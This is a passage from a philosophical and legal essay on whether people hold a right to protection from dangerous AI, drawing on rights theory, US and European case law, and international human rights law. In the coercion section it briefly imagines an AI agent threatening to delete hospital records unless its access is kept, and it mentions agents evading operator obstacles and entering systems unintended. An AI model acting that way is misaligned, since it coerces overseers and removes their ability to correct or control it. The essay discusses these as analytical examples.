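The obvious reply is that each person can claim protection from the state she lives under. Collins objects that this state may be unable to provide it, and gives the example of health care in Gaza, where equipment has to cross borders that Egypt and Israel control. Similarly, Australia may be unable to protect its residents from an AI laboratory in California. Other philosophers say that humanity as a whole owes the duty. But humanity has no procedure for making decisions, and if it failed in its duty,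 the blame would fall even on people who had done more than their share.

Raz replies more convincingly that you can know every child has a right to education without knowing whether the parents or the community must provide it, and that the reasons for the right help to settle that question. Likewise, the woman could have a right to protection from dangerous AI before anyone works out how the American and Australian governments should divide the job. This reply works if somebody can protect her and the only question is who, but not if the system is one that nobody knows how to control.

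*Human Rights, Claimability and the Uses of Abstraction* (2013) argues that O'Neill was wrong to target rights to welfare. Abstract rights are a more natural target, because whether someone can claim a right depends on more than knowing who bears the duty. "A right to safe AI" is certainly abstract, but "a right that the national regulator test every frontier model before release" is specific enough to take to court. O'Neill can reply, in line with her original point, that nobody has such a right until a parliament has set up the regulator.

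Collins mostly accepts O'Neill's objection and settles for a right to consideration. Every agent would owe it to every human being to deliberate fairly about her basic needs and act accordingly. OpenAI would then owe the woman a serious attempt to take her safety into account when it decided how to run its agents, and the American government would owe her the same consideration. This is much less than a guarantee, because a government that considered her fairly might still spend its money on malaria. But a company that never asked whose systems its agents could reach would have violated the right.

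### Safety as a public good

A public good is something that many people can enjoy without leaving less for others. Marmor (2001), in *Do We Have a Right to Common Goods?*, gives street lighting as the classic example. Safety from a society-wide AI disaster is also a public good, and nobody could save the Australian woman from human extinction without saving everyone else. Private buyers spend too little on such goods because they can enjoy what others have paid for. Governments therefore pay for them out of taxes and, ideally, decide how much to buy by comparing costs with benefits. In defence, for example, no citizen has a right to a particular number of warships.

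Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, draw on climate change, nuclear safety and global health to examine how well the public-good framework fits advanced AI. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* calls on states to require regular testing and independent audits before release. States could also require independent experts to approve the developer's safety case (its argument that the model is safe enough) for the riskiest models. Defenders of a right to safe AI call for much the same measures, which a sceptic can support without believing in the right.

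An example shows why the sceptic prefers weighing costs and benefits to appealing to rights. Suppose a testing programme costs $1 billion a year and lowers each person's chance of dying in an AI disaster that year by one in a million. Across 8 billion people, it prevents an average of 8,000 deaths a year. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the programme's annual benefit is worth $80 billion, far more than it costs. But the woman's own share of that benefit is worth only $10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = $10. On Raz's theory, she has a right to the programme only if her interest is reason enough to put somebody under a duty to provide it, and a $10 benefit seems a poor reason to make anybody spend $1 billion.

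That comparison is unfair to her because it sets one person's benefit against everybody's costs. If 150 million American taxpayers share the bill, each pays less than $7, which is less than her $10 benefit. But the sceptic's point applies again if the programme costs more than $1.5 billion a year, because each taxpayer then loses more than she gains. The programme is still worth having at any price up to $80 billion, but between those two figures it can be justified only by adding up everyone's benefits.

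Marmor denies that public goods pose any special problem for rights. He says people have a right to clean air because their interest in it is important enough to justify duties, even though the air benefits everyone and cleaning it takes joint action. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron is more doubtful about rights to goods that people can enjoy only together, such as the conviviality of a party. Safety isn't like that, since each person has her own life to lose. Marmor is right that people can have a right to a public good, but his example is an easy one because breathing polluted air every day is a large burden on each person. The arithmetic is a problem only for small risks spread over many people.

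For those risks, a defender can appeal to a right that people hold as a group. Raz thinks that such rights represent the cumulative interests of the members, so the public could have a claim worth $80 billion even if no member has one worth more than $10. But the claim would then belong to the public and not to the woman herself.

Cost-benefit analysis also has a gap, because it protects only the people whose benefits somebody counts. If the American government counted only its own population of about 340 million, the programme would be worth $3.4 billion, and a version that cost $5 billion would fail. The woman in Australia would not be counted. If she has a right, leaving her out is more than a choice of accounting method, because it wrongs her.

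### People who are not yet born

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. The proposal for a right to a long-term human future allowed "we" to include them, but it is doubtful that they can hold such a right. If an AI disaster killed everyone in 2040, a child who would have been born in 2060 would never exist, so the disaster would not violate any right of hers. Future people could still have rights against a bad future, because they would exist to live in it.

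The claim that a policy harms future people faces what the British philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. Suppose a government lets companies release AI systems that nobody can correct, and a man born in 2100 lives his whole life under their control. Under a stricter policy, people would have taken different jobs, moved to different cities and had children at different times, so this man would almost certainly never have been born. If his life is worth living, the policy has not made him worse off. An interest theorist then has to explain which of his interests it damaged.

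The most promising answer is that his complaint doesn't depend on that comparison. Someone who buries a bomb with a 150-year timer wrongs the child it kills. It would be odd if the bomber could clear himself by showing that his digging had held up traffic, so that different couples met and different children were born. The man born in 2100 is subject to a power he can't check, whatever would have happened under another policy. But nobody today can know who he will be. People now can owe at most a duty to whoever turns out to exist, which a sceptic will say looks very like a duty to nobody in particular.

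### Duties without a right-holder

Sceptics can accept duties of that kind. Raz, whose theory contributed much to the positive view, argued in *Right-Based Moralities* that some fundamental moral duties do not derive from rights. A sceptic can therefore hold that companies must test their agents and governments must inspect the companies, because this benefits everyone collectively.

Such duties can still be strict. Noema suggests that AI engineers should have an individual duty to protect the public interest, as doctors and lawyers do. An engineer who hid a dangerous test result would violate it even if no disaster followed, and a professional body could expel them. Duties like this also fit the case of extinction better than rights do, because they don't require a future person to hold the claim. But they would change the woman's position after a breach. A regulator could decide whether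 to fine OpenAI, and she could ask the company what had happened, but it would not owe her an answer.

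## Whether the comparison with rights against coercion holds

Someone who denies that the woman in Australia has a claim to inspections of OpenAI's agents would probably not say the same about the police. If her government disbanded its police forces tomorrow, most people would think it had wronged her, and not just that it had chosen a bad policy. Defenders of the positive view can turn this into an argument:

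1. People have a right not to be coerced.
2. That right requires police and courts, because some people will coerce others unless somebody stops them.
3. AI systems that nobody controls threaten people in much the same way.
4. So people's right against such systems requires somebody to oversee them.

The second step is a short version of Shue's argument about physical security. Nearly everyone already accepts having police, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to explain why AI is different.

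The right in the first premise can only be a right against *wrongful* coercion, because tax collectors and police officers coerce people every day, often rightly. With that small change, almost nobody rejects the premise. The second and third premises are much less secure.

### Whether the right brings police with it

Nozick accepted the right against coercion but denied that it includes a claim to police protection. He imagined people without a government who band together for defence and then pay firms to protect them. Large firms have an advantage, so one firm comes to dominate each area. A summary by Essential Scholars (2023) points out that none of this violates anyone's rights, since customers join voluntarily.

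The dominant firm then forbids people to use risky methods of enforcement against its customers, and Nozick calls the result an "ultraminimal state". The article *Minimal State* explains that this state protects only its clients, not the "independents" who live among them. An independent has a right not to be robbed, but a guard who drives past while someone robs her doesn't wrong her, because she hasn't paid for protection and so has no claim to his help.

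Protection from AI could be sold in the same way, though nobody could buy private protection from extinction. Hospitals could hire firms to keep agents out of their computers, and patients at hospitals that couldn't afford it would go unprotected. But Nozick's firm owes independents some protection as compensation for stopping them from enforcing their own rights. By the same reasoning, the woman can claim some protection because she isn't allowed to switch off OpenAI's agents herself, but only enough to make up for that loss.

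Followers of the philosopher Immanuel Kant see a much closer connection between rights and enforcement. Ripstein (2009), in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, reconstructs an argument of Kant's that doesn't depend on people being selfish or violent. Suppose two farmers, a man and a woman, each own a field and there is no state. If he stays off her field without any assurance that she will stay off his, he lets her use his property for her purposes. He has no duty to accept that, even if she is in fact a good neighbour, because nobody has to assume that other people are virtuous. She is in the same position. Only a public authority with power over both of them can provide the assurance, so without one neither has an enforceable duty to stay off the other's land.

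Kant's argument about assurance would make an excellent second premise if it covered rights over one's own body, but Ripstein points out that it applies only to *acquired* rights, such as property and contracts. People may defend their own bodies whether or not anyone has given them assurances. The argument therefore supports protection against an agent that steals files better than protection against one that kills people, which makes it less useful to anyone who worries mainly about being killed.

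The assurance Kant has in mind also consists mostly of remedies. If someone destroys your pen, you still have a right to a pen, and a court can make him replace it, but no court can make a killer restore your life. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, courts provide oversight, whereas someone an AI system might kill needs that system to be under control.

A more useful argument of Kant's is that people disagree about how rights apply to particular cases, and nobody has to defer to the other party's judgement. Suppose OpenAI thinks that a month of testing makes an agent safe enough to run, and the woman thinks it needs a year. Neither can settle what the company owes her just by deciding it. Ripstein presents this as a defect in a system of private rights, but the reasoning extends to dangers to the body. It supports having a public body set the standard, even if every company is honest.

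Attanasio (2015), in *The State Obligation to Protect*, notes that Hobbes and Locke both justified the state partly by the need for security but wrote little about why an established state must go on protecting people. Attanasio rejects several explanations, including that the state implicitly promises protection and that protection is a condition of its legitimacy. He argues instead that the state is a fiduciary, someone who manages other people's affairs and must reasonably advance their purposes, and that everyone's purposes include staying safe from violence. On this account, the woman has a claim against Australia because she is in its territory, but she doesn't obviously have one against the United States, the country that could inspect OpenAI.

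### The American answer

American courts have mostly ruled that people cannot claim protection. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *DeShaney v. Winnebago County Department of Social Services* (1989). Joshua DeShaney lived with his father in Wisconsin. In January 1982 the county's social services department learned that the father might be hitting him. A year later a hospital admitted Joshua with bruises and abrasions. A team of doctors, police and social workers found too little evidence to keep him from his father, and a court sent him home. A caseworker visited every month and recorded suspicious injuries. In March 1984 the father beat four-year-old Joshua into a coma, leaving him with severe, permanent brain damage.

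Joshua and his mother sued the county under the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states from depriving anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. They lost by six votes to three. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that the clause limits what a state may do and does not guarantee "certain minimal levels of safety and security". In his view, its framers wanted to protect people from the state, and left it to democratic politics to decide how far the state should protect them from each other.

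Rehnquist recognised an exception for people in custody. A state that locks someone up must feed him and keep him reasonably safe, because it has taken away his ability to look after himself. Wisconsin had not locked Joshua up. It may have known about the danger he faced, but it "played no part" in creating that danger and did nothing to make him more vulnerable. Rehnquist added that if the social workers had taken Joshua away too soon, they would probably have faced a claim under the same clause for intruding on the family.

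Justice Brennan's dissent resembles Nozick's point about independents. Wisconsin had told its citizens to report child abuse to one department. Neighbours, doctors and police did so, and each could then feel that their job was done. If the department did nothing, nobody else would step in. Brennan concluded that a state that cuts off private help and then refuses to help is responsible for the resulting harm.

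*DeShaney* left open whether a state could create a claim to protection by passing a law that orders officials to act. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Town of Castle Rock, Colorado v. Gonzales* (2005) made that very difficult. Jessica Gonzales had a restraining order against her estranged husband. Following a Colorado statute, the order carried a notice that police "shall use every reasonable means to enforce" it. According to her complaint, which the court had to assume was true, he took their three young daughters one evening in June 1999. She contacted the police repeatedly from about 7:30 p.m., and they kept telling her to wait. At 12:50 a.m. she went to the police station, where an officer took her report and then went to dinner. At about 3:20 a.m. her husband arrived at the station and opened fire. The police shot him dead and found the girls' bodies in his truck.

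Gonzales argued that the order entitled her to enforcement, and that the town had taken this entitlement away without due process. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, rejected this argument. Police have traditionally used discretion even when a statute appears to command an arrest, and the court wanted a clearer sign that Colorado meant to end that discretion. Even if enforcement had been mandatory, that alone would not have entitled *her* to it.

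That last step matters most for AI because it draws Hohfeld's distinction between having a duty and owing it to someone. Suppose Congress ordered a regulator to test every frontier model and the regulator let one be released untested. After *Castle Rock*, a person injured by the model could not assume that the regulator had violated her rights, since the statute might have created a duty to the public but not to anyone in particular.

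American courts used the same reasoning in ordinary negligence cases long before DeShaney. *Affirmative Duty and Constitutional Tort* (Wells and Eaton, 1982) describes the case of Linda Riss, a New York woman whose rejected suitor repeatedly threatened her. The police refused her request for protection, and a man the suitor had hired then threw lye in her face. The court dismissed her claim because it did not want judges to decide how a city should use its limited police. A dissenting judge summed up the city's case as "Because we owe a duty to everyone, we owe it to nobody."

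DeShaney, then, does not prove that people have no moral right to protection. Armacost (1996), in *Affirmative Duties, Systemic Harms, and the Due Process Clause*, defends decisions like this one by arguing that judges are badly placed to set budgets for public services. That is a reason for courts to stay out, but legislators could still owe people protection. The concern about budgets may also be overstated. *Public Duties for the New City* reports that at least a dozen states have abolished or narrowed the rule about duties to the public in areas other than policing, and that none has faced catastrophic costs.

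### The European answer

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998) gave a different answer on facts almost as bad. Paul Paget-Lewis, a teacher in London, became attached to a pupil, Ahmet Osman. He photographed the boy, gave him money and changed his own name to Paul Ahmet Yildirim Osman. Someone threw a brick through the family's window, burst their car tyres and jammed their front door with glue. In December 1987 Paget-Lewis drove into a vehicle carrying one of Ahmet's friends. The police decided to arrest him for minor criminal damage, but he disappeared. In March 1988 he shot Ahmet's father dead and wounded Ahmet.

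Ahmet and his mother relied on the right to life in Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court held that a state must take appropriate steps to safeguard life as well as refrain from killing. It must have effective criminal laws and a system to enforce them, and sometimes it must also take practical measures to protect a particular person. A state breaches the duty to protect a particular person if its authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person's life from someone else's criminal acts, and did not take reasonable measures within their powers that might have been expected to avoid the risk.

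The British government wanted a stricter test, under which the family would have had to show something like gross negligence. The court rejected this because it would not protect people effectively. It also said that the duty must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden, and that the police must respect the rights of suspects. Under the court's test, the family still lost on Article 2, by seventeen votes to three, according to Global Health Rights' *Osman v. United Kingdom*. The police had suspected Paget-Lewis of minor criminal damage, but the judges saw no evidence that pointed to him. A psychiatrist had found no mental illness, and the judges found no point when the police should have known that he was a danger to the family's lives.

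Joshua's caseworker, by contrast, later said that she "just knew the phone would ring some day" with news of his death. His case would have been much stronger under the *Osman* test, and so would Gonzales's if the police ought to have realised how dangerous her husband was. The second premise of the coercion argument is therefore roughly true in European human rights law and roughly false in American constitutional law.

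The woman in Australia could not use *Osman*, since neither her country nor the United States belongs to the Convention. Even in Britain, she would struggle to meet the test. Deka Chambers' *Failure to remove claims* (2022) quotes the English Court of Appeal, which called the *Osman* threshold "a very high degree of risk". She would have to show that the authorities should have foreseen an immediate danger to her in particular. A patient could perhaps show this if a regulator did nothing despite knowing that an agent was already altering drug doses at her hospital.

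Her better argument would rest on the general duty to have effective laws and enforcement, which a state owes to everyone in its jurisdiction. *Osman* describes that duty in terms of crime. (European judges have also applied the right to life to dangerous activities such as industrial plants, which are closer to AI than a stalker is.)

### Whether an AI system can coerce

Even if the right against coercion does require someone to provide police, the argument works only if AI resembles coercion. In *Coercion*, Kiener distinguishes physical from volitional coercion. In physical coercion, one person determines another's bodily movements, for instance by pushing her to the floor or locking her up. In volitional coercion, one person arranges another's situation so that she has to do something to avoid harm, as a robber does when he demands money at gunpoint.

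Most of the modern debate about threats starts from Nozick's 1969 essay. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off unless she complies, so whether a proposal is a threat depends on the baseline used for comparison. Nozick imagines a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day offers to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain thing. This is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, but a threat if the baseline is what morality requires, since nobody should beat the slave at all. Nozick chose whichever baseline the recipient would prefer, which here is the moral one, so the slave owner is making a threat.

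Alan Wertheimer's "two-pronged" theory defines coercion in moral terms. The proposal must be wrongful, and the victim must be morally entitled to give in to it. For example, you may damage a stranger's car if someone threatens to cut off your arm unless you do, but you may not kill a stranger to save your flowers from a similar threat.

Suppose an AI agent controls a hospital's records and tells the administrator it will delete them if she revokes its access. Her situation is the same as if a human blackmailer had written the message. Kiener reports that almost all theorists think only a person or group can coerce, and that mere circumstances can't. But by circumstances they mean things like a blizzard that forces a driver to turn back. Unlike a blizzard, the agent makes a demand and can adjust it to her reply. If minimal agents can dominate people, as Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's account suggests,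 it is hard to see why they couldn't also coerce them. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* distinguishes theories that focus on how the victim's situation changes from those that focus on the coercer. It should be easier to count the agent as a coercer under the first kind of theory.

If a criminal had told the agent to send the message, he would be using the agent to coerce the administrator, much as a robber uses a gun. The danger is real, but ordinary laws against extortion cover it, and the police already have a duty to investigate. The case therefore doesn't support the argument for oversight, which was meant to apply to systems that nobody controls.

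A company can also put pressure on people through a system it controls. Suppose every hospital in a city depends on one company's agent, and the company says it will withdraw the agent unless the hospitals hand over their patients' data. Compared with what usually happens, that is a threat. On Wertheimer's theory, it is coercion only if the proposal is wrongful, which may depend on whether the company owes the hospitals continued service. If it does, one must know what an AI company owes people before judging whether it coerces them, so the right against coercion cannot be used to work out what it owes.

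More seriously, most of the dangers in the debate involve no coercion of either type. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal without demanding anything from anyone, and nobody at the company meant it to go there. A system that poisoned a city's water would kill people without forcing them to do anything. On any of these definitions, the third premise is false for the dangers people worry about most.

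Harm from AI is often more like an accident than like coercion. Governments inspect dams and aircraft, though neither coerces anyone, and people who live below a dam have a good complaint if nobody inspects it. In *What Is Public Safety?*, Friedman argues that nothing special about protection from violence makes it a higher duty of government than providing things like clean water. His example is Flint, Michigan, where the water was unsafe and the state's governor admitted that government had failed the residents. If Friedman is right, defenders of a right to safe AI need to show only that AI endangers people as unsafe water does, not that it coerces them.

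The accident model isn't perfect either, because an AI agent may look for a way around any obstacle its operators set up, which a cracked dam doesn't do. The agent is more like a tiger in a private zoo in this respect. The tiger coerces nobody and commits no crime, but it may test the fence, and nobody thinks the neighbours should have to wait for it to escape before someone inspects the fence.

### Differences that matter

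Policing and AI oversight differ in several other ways, not all of which favour the same side. Joshua and the Osmans could be identified beforehand, whereas nobody can say in advance whom an AI system will hurt. In court this counts heavily against the woman, because the *Osman* test requires a risk to an identified person. It counts for much less morally, since a city that stopped enforcing its laws against murder would wrong its residents before anybody knew who the victims would be. But she does lose a claim to special measures on her behalf, such as a police guard outside her house.

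Another difference is that governments permit AI development, and many people profit from it. Mugging is illegal, so a police officer who sees one doesn't have to ask whether its benefits justify it. An AI inspector does have to ask this about a risky system, and will sometimes have to let it run, which weakens the comparison. But an AI company has an office, a bank account and a product to sell, so inspectors can find it and a government can make it pay for the inspection. In this respect, overseeing a lawful industry should be easier than policing.

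People can also do much less to defend themselves. You can lock your door against a burglar or run away from a mugger, but the woman didn't know that OpenAI's agent existed. This supports the argument and helps to fill the gap that Ripstein identified. Kant could treat the right to one's body as secure without a state because people may defend themselves, but a right to self-defence is of little use against something you can't detect. Brennan's reasoning also supports her claim, since the law forbids her to interfere with the company's computers. Rehnquist would reply that the law forbids everyone to do that, and that this prohibition is nothing like locking her up.

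The last difference concerns the protectors, who may themselves coerce people. *Public Duties for the New City* describes American police who both fail to protect people and attack them, and cites a figure of three police killings a day. Overseers of AI would be armed less often, and searching a data centre is less intrusive than searching a home. But officials who monitor what a model does may end up reading what its users write. A government that can stop or redirect any frontier model also has the kind of unchecked power that the freedom view condemns, unless courts and legislators can restrain it. This doesn't defeat the argument, since people need police even though police are dangerous, but any right to oversight must include limits on the overseers.

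### Whether governments help to create the danger

Rehnquist's remark that Wisconsin had played no part in creating the danger to Joshua suggests that a state that does play a part may owe protection. Lower federal courts have developed this idea into the doctrine of state-created danger. Brennan mentioned an earlier case in which police arrested the guardian of three young children and left the children beside a busy highway at night. An appeals court found that the officers had violated due process. But Armacost describes a woman whose claim against the government failed. Police had arrested the driver she was with and left her in a dangerous part of a city, and she was raped as she walked to a shop to phone for a ride.

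A government that merely allows a company to run an unsafe agent has stood by, as Wisconsin did. A government that funds the company, or offers it a contract that it would lose by testing for longer, has done more. Wells and Eaton describe a case in which a New Jersey city gave a policeman a revolver and he shot someone with it while drunk and off duty. The court held that by arming him the city had taken on a duty to supervise him.

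Another of their cases is even closer to that of a government installing an AI system in a public clinic. Officials in Washington found a parolee a job as a handyman in a block of flats and didn't tell his employer that he had a history of sex offences and was a suspect in three murders. The parolee killed a resident, and the court held that the officials had owed the residents a duty. If a health ministry knew that an agent had given patients lethal doses in trials, and installed it without telling the clinic, the ministry would be in much the same position as those officials.

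These analogies don't extend to every kind of support. Governments build the roads that robbers use to escape, but nobody calls robbery a state-created danger for that reason. Attanasio rejects the theory that states owe protection because they help cause most violence in their territory. A general tax break for software companies seems too remote from any particular death to create a duty, but an order to a company to remove a safeguard doesn't seem too remote. For acts in between, much depends on what officials knew. The English Court of Appeal's comment on *Osman* supports this view, because the court said that a much lower risk is enough when the danger comes from something the authority itself proposes to do.

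### How much of the argument survives

A defender of the argument should drop coercion from it and ask for reasonable protection instead of a guarantee. The argument would then look like this:

1. People have a right that others not kill or seriously injure them, or wrongly expose them to a serious risk of it.
2. If people can't protect themselves from such a danger, and the state forbids them to stop it by force, the state owes them reasonable protection.
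3. Some AI systems pose such a danger.
4. So the state owes people reasonable oversight of those systems.

This version is plausible. Its second premise draws on both Nozick and Brennan, who agreed on little else, and covers accidents as well as attacks. American constitutional law rejects that premise, but largely because of the wording of one clause and concerns about the proper role of judges. Those reasons don't apply to a legislature deciding what it owes people.

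This conclusion is more modest than the original one. A government that owes only reasonable protection may consider costs, so the argument doesn't support a claim to have every model tested. If oversight can't make a system acceptably safe, reasonable protection would mean forbidding anyone to run it. The argument also doesn't establish what OpenAI owes the woman, just as the case for having police doesn't establish what muggers owe their victims. The duty it supports falls on the state she lives in. To extend that duty to the United States, a defender would have to show that the US government helped create the danger to her, or that states owe protection to people outside their borders.

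## What states and companies owe under human rights law

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, by the legal scholars Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden, argues that international law already obliges every state to regulate AI that might wipe out humanity, and that a state owes this even to people abroad if the danger starts on its own soil. This human rights argument could extend the duty to the United States. If the argument is correct, campaigners may not need a new right to safe AI, because the right to life already contains much of that right. The argument concerns extinction, not stolen files, so the Medicare breach would matter to it only as evidence that developers can lose control of their systems.

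It has four steps:

1. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats to their lives, including threats from private companies, as well as not to kill them.
2. This duty covers threats that are grave but uncertain, because the right to life includes the precautionary principle.
3. Human extinction caused by AI is a grave but uncertain threat.
4. So states must regulate the AI activities that might cause it.

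### Foreseeable threats

The first and most secure step is that states must exercise due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life. This duty comes from Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects life, as interpreted in General Comment 36 (2019) by the Human Rights Committee, the panel of experts that monitors the Covenant. A state can violate the right even if nobody dies. The Committee's examples include industrial accidents, disease and pollution, so the threat doesn't have to come from an attacker. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden reasonably infer that the duty would also cover an AI system that had escaped all human control. The duty is broader than the *Osman* duty to take special measures, which applies only when an identified person is at risk.

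General comments are the Committee's reading of the treaty and do not bind states. The International Court of Justice has said that it gives the Committee's interpretations great weight, but a government can still dispute them. It could also deny that extinction is *reasonably* foreseeable, since experts disagree about it. This is harder to argue now than when the Committee wrote the comment, because the heads of the leading AI companies say in public that their products might end civilisation. A government can hardly claim that nobody warned it, though it may still think that they are wrong.

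The second step has less support in the comment. The Committee endorsed a "precautionary approach", but in a paragraph about environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden also cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022) to show that a threat need not be imminent. Torres Strait Islanders complained that Australia was failing to protect their low-lying islands from the rising sea, and the Committee considered dangers 10 to 15 years ahead. But the distance of the threat weakened their claim. Most members found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. The islanders won on other grounds, their rights to home and family life and to their culture.

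### Rubbish tips, mudslides and cyanide

The European Court of Human Rights has said more about what a state must do. The applicant in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) lived with his family in a slum beside a rubbish tip in Istanbul. In April 1993 methane in the tip exploded, and the landslide that followed killed 39 people, nine of them his close relatives. The court held that Turkey had violated the right to life. It said a state must have laws and administrative arrangements that effectively deter threats to life. For dangerous activities, this means regulating their licensing, setup, operation, security and supervision, and compelling everyone concerned to take practical precautions. The court particularly stressed the public's right to information.

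This comes close to describing the regulator that Australia plans to set up. If running AI agents counts as a dangerous activity, European states already owe people something like licensing and inspection. The emphasis on information would also help someone in the Australian woman's position.

However, the danger in *Öneryıldız* was known, as experts had warned the authorities about the methane nearly two years before the explosion. In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), mudslides killed several people in the mountain town of Tyrnauz, where mudslides were common. The authorities had not repaired a protective dam that an earlier mudslide had damaged, and had set up no warning system. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden describe the dangerous-activities cases as dealing with threats that had yet to materialise. That was true when the state should have acted, but by the time these two cases reached the court,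 people had died and the causes were known.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden themselves distinguish risks that scientists agree on, risks whose likelihood is unclear, and threats whose existence scientists dispute. They put extinction by AI among the disputed threats. Scientists agree on the risk from methane in a rubbish tip. The two judgments show that a state must act on a known danger before anyone is killed, but they do not show that it must act on a disputed one.

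*Tătar v. Romania* (2009) comes closer. A father and son lived near a gold-processing plant in Baia Mare that used sodium cyanide. In January 2000 a dam at the plant broke and released contaminated water into the rivers. The two could not prove that the pollution had worsened the son's asthma. The court still ruled for them, relying on the precautionary principle, because Romania had not properly assessed the plant's risks or informed people living nearby.

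Applied to AI, this duty would require a government to investigate a frontier developer's activities and tell the public what it found, even if nobody could prove any harm. But *Tătar* supports the second step of the argument only by analogy. It concerned pollution with cyanide, which nobody doubted was poisonous, and Romania had violated the right to private and family life, not the right to life.

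### Precaution outside environmental law

The best-known statement of the precautionary principle, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, is that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Small island states had argued for the principle the year before, during climate negotiations. Their representative said they could not wait for conclusive proof because "The proof, we fear, will kill us." The same is true of extinction by AI, since the only conclusive proof would be the extinction itself.

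The Rio Declaration's wording of the precautionary principle covers only the environment. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden conclude that it is nonetheless a general principle of international law, because states have since applied it to food safety, chemicals and biotechnology, and European Union courts apply it to health and consumer protection generally. They also cite authorities who disagree. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal body said that the principle still lacked an authoritative formulation outside environmental law. In 2006 a WTO panel found that no international court had yet recognised it as general or customary law, and in 2007 the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst wrote that in general international law it did not extend beyond the environment. Even the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which is friendlier to the principle than most courts, described only a "trend"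 towards making it customary law in 2011.

A defender of the argument could drop the principle and rely on due diligence, which the right to life already requires. The same tribunal held that a state sponsoring deep-seabed mining is not diligent if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", even when the evidence is insufficient. A government that never looked into its AI companies would fail that test, but one that investigated them carefully and decided the danger was remote might pass. Due diligence is therefore a stronger basis for a duty to investigate than for a duty to license.

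Lawyers also disagree about whether the precautionary principle requires a state to act or only allows it to. James Crawford, a leading authority on international law, wrote that the principle can imply that regulation is *justified* when the evidence is unclear. In trade law, a government that restricts a product based on the views of a respected minority of scientists therefore has a defence if another country complains. A government that restricted frontier models could use the same defence. In Hohfeld's terms, however, this is a privilege to regulate, which doesn't give anyone a claim that the state do so.

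The most demanding reading requires anyone who wants to carry out a dangerous activity to prove first that it is safe. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden find this logical for AI because developers hold most of the information about their own systems, but they accept that the reading lacks enough international support. The International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in a 2010 case about pulp mills on the Uruguay river. Nobody can yet prove that a frontier model is safe, so such a rule would effectively ban these models.

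### Whether precaution forbids everything

Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Most decisions carry risks on every side, so a rule against taking uncertain risks would forbid regulation, inaction and everything in between. For example, a government that lets a company train a new model risks losing control of the model, but if it stops the company, people may die of a disease the model would have helped to cure. A strong precautionary principle would forbid both choices, so it gives the government no guidance.

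Others have turned this into an argument against regulating AI. The American law professor John McGinnis says that AI's benefits are certain while there is no consensus about the existential risk, so governments should wait until they know more. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden reply that such critics have misused Sunstein, who accepts an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for cases where the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability. Under that principle, regulators should keep a large margin of safety, using the cheapest means that will achieve it.

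This is a good reply to people who cite Sunstein as an opponent of all precaution. It doesn't fully answer his objection, because opponents of regulation also warn of catastrophes. Some say a pause would give a hostile government the lead, and others say it would leave people defenceless against the next pandemic. An anti-catastrophe principle is no help in choosing between two catastrophes without some idea of how likely each one is, and the principle was meant for cases where nobody knows the likelihoods. It is best used to support measures that reduce one danger without adding much to another, such as independent testing and compulsory incident reports. A ban isn't obviously a measure of that kind.

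If states do have a duty, they also have considerable freedom in how they carry it out, which the European court calls a margin of appreciation. In *Budayeva* it said that this margin is wider for natural disasters than for dangerous human activities, which favours stricter duties over AI. Even so, a state with a reasonably serious system of supervision would probably satisfy the court, even if it did not test every model before release. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden leave the form of regulation for others to work out, so on their argument the woman might be entitled to some regulation but could not insist on any particular test.

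### A danger that everyone shares

The European court hears complaints from people who claim to be victims of a violation, and it is hard for people to show that they are victims when a danger threatens everybody equally. The court faced this problem in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024). An association of older Swiss women and four of its members complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change, which exposed them to dangerous heatwaves.

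The court rejected the four women's own applications. It held that individuals count as victims only if they are intensely exposed to the effects of climate change and have a pressing need for individual protection. It set this threshold especially high because otherwise almost anyone could bring such a case. But the court let the association sue on behalf of people whose lives and health were at risk, and ruled that gaps in Switzerland's climate rules violated the right to private and family life. It found no need to decide whether the right to life applied.

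Someone who sued over the risk of extinction by AI would be in a weaker position than those four women. The women could at least show that heat kills older women more often than most people, whereas extinction would kill everyone. An association might do better, but the court justified that exception by the special features of climate change. Governments had accepted the science and promised in treaties to cut emissions. Governments have not agreed on the risk of extinction by AI or promised to reduce it by any measurable amount.

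Shany, lead author of General Comment 36, points out that many ordinary AI harms are scattered and hard to see, which makes a system that relies on individual victims to come forward largely ineffective. The woman in Australia, for example, couldn't have complained in July because nobody had told her about the breach.

She would also have to establish that the United States owes her anything. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden rely on a 2017 advisory opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which held that a state can be responsible for significant environmental damage to people abroad caused by activity on its territory. The European court has been much less willing to hold states responsible for harm to people abroad. On the same day as the Swiss judgment, it ruled in *Duarte Agostinho v. Portugal and 32 Others* on a complaint by six young people in Portugal about the emissions of 33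 countries. It held that the other 32 countries had no jurisdiction over the applicants, and dismissed the case against Portugal because they hadn't first tried the Portuguese courts.

### How far any of this binds the United States

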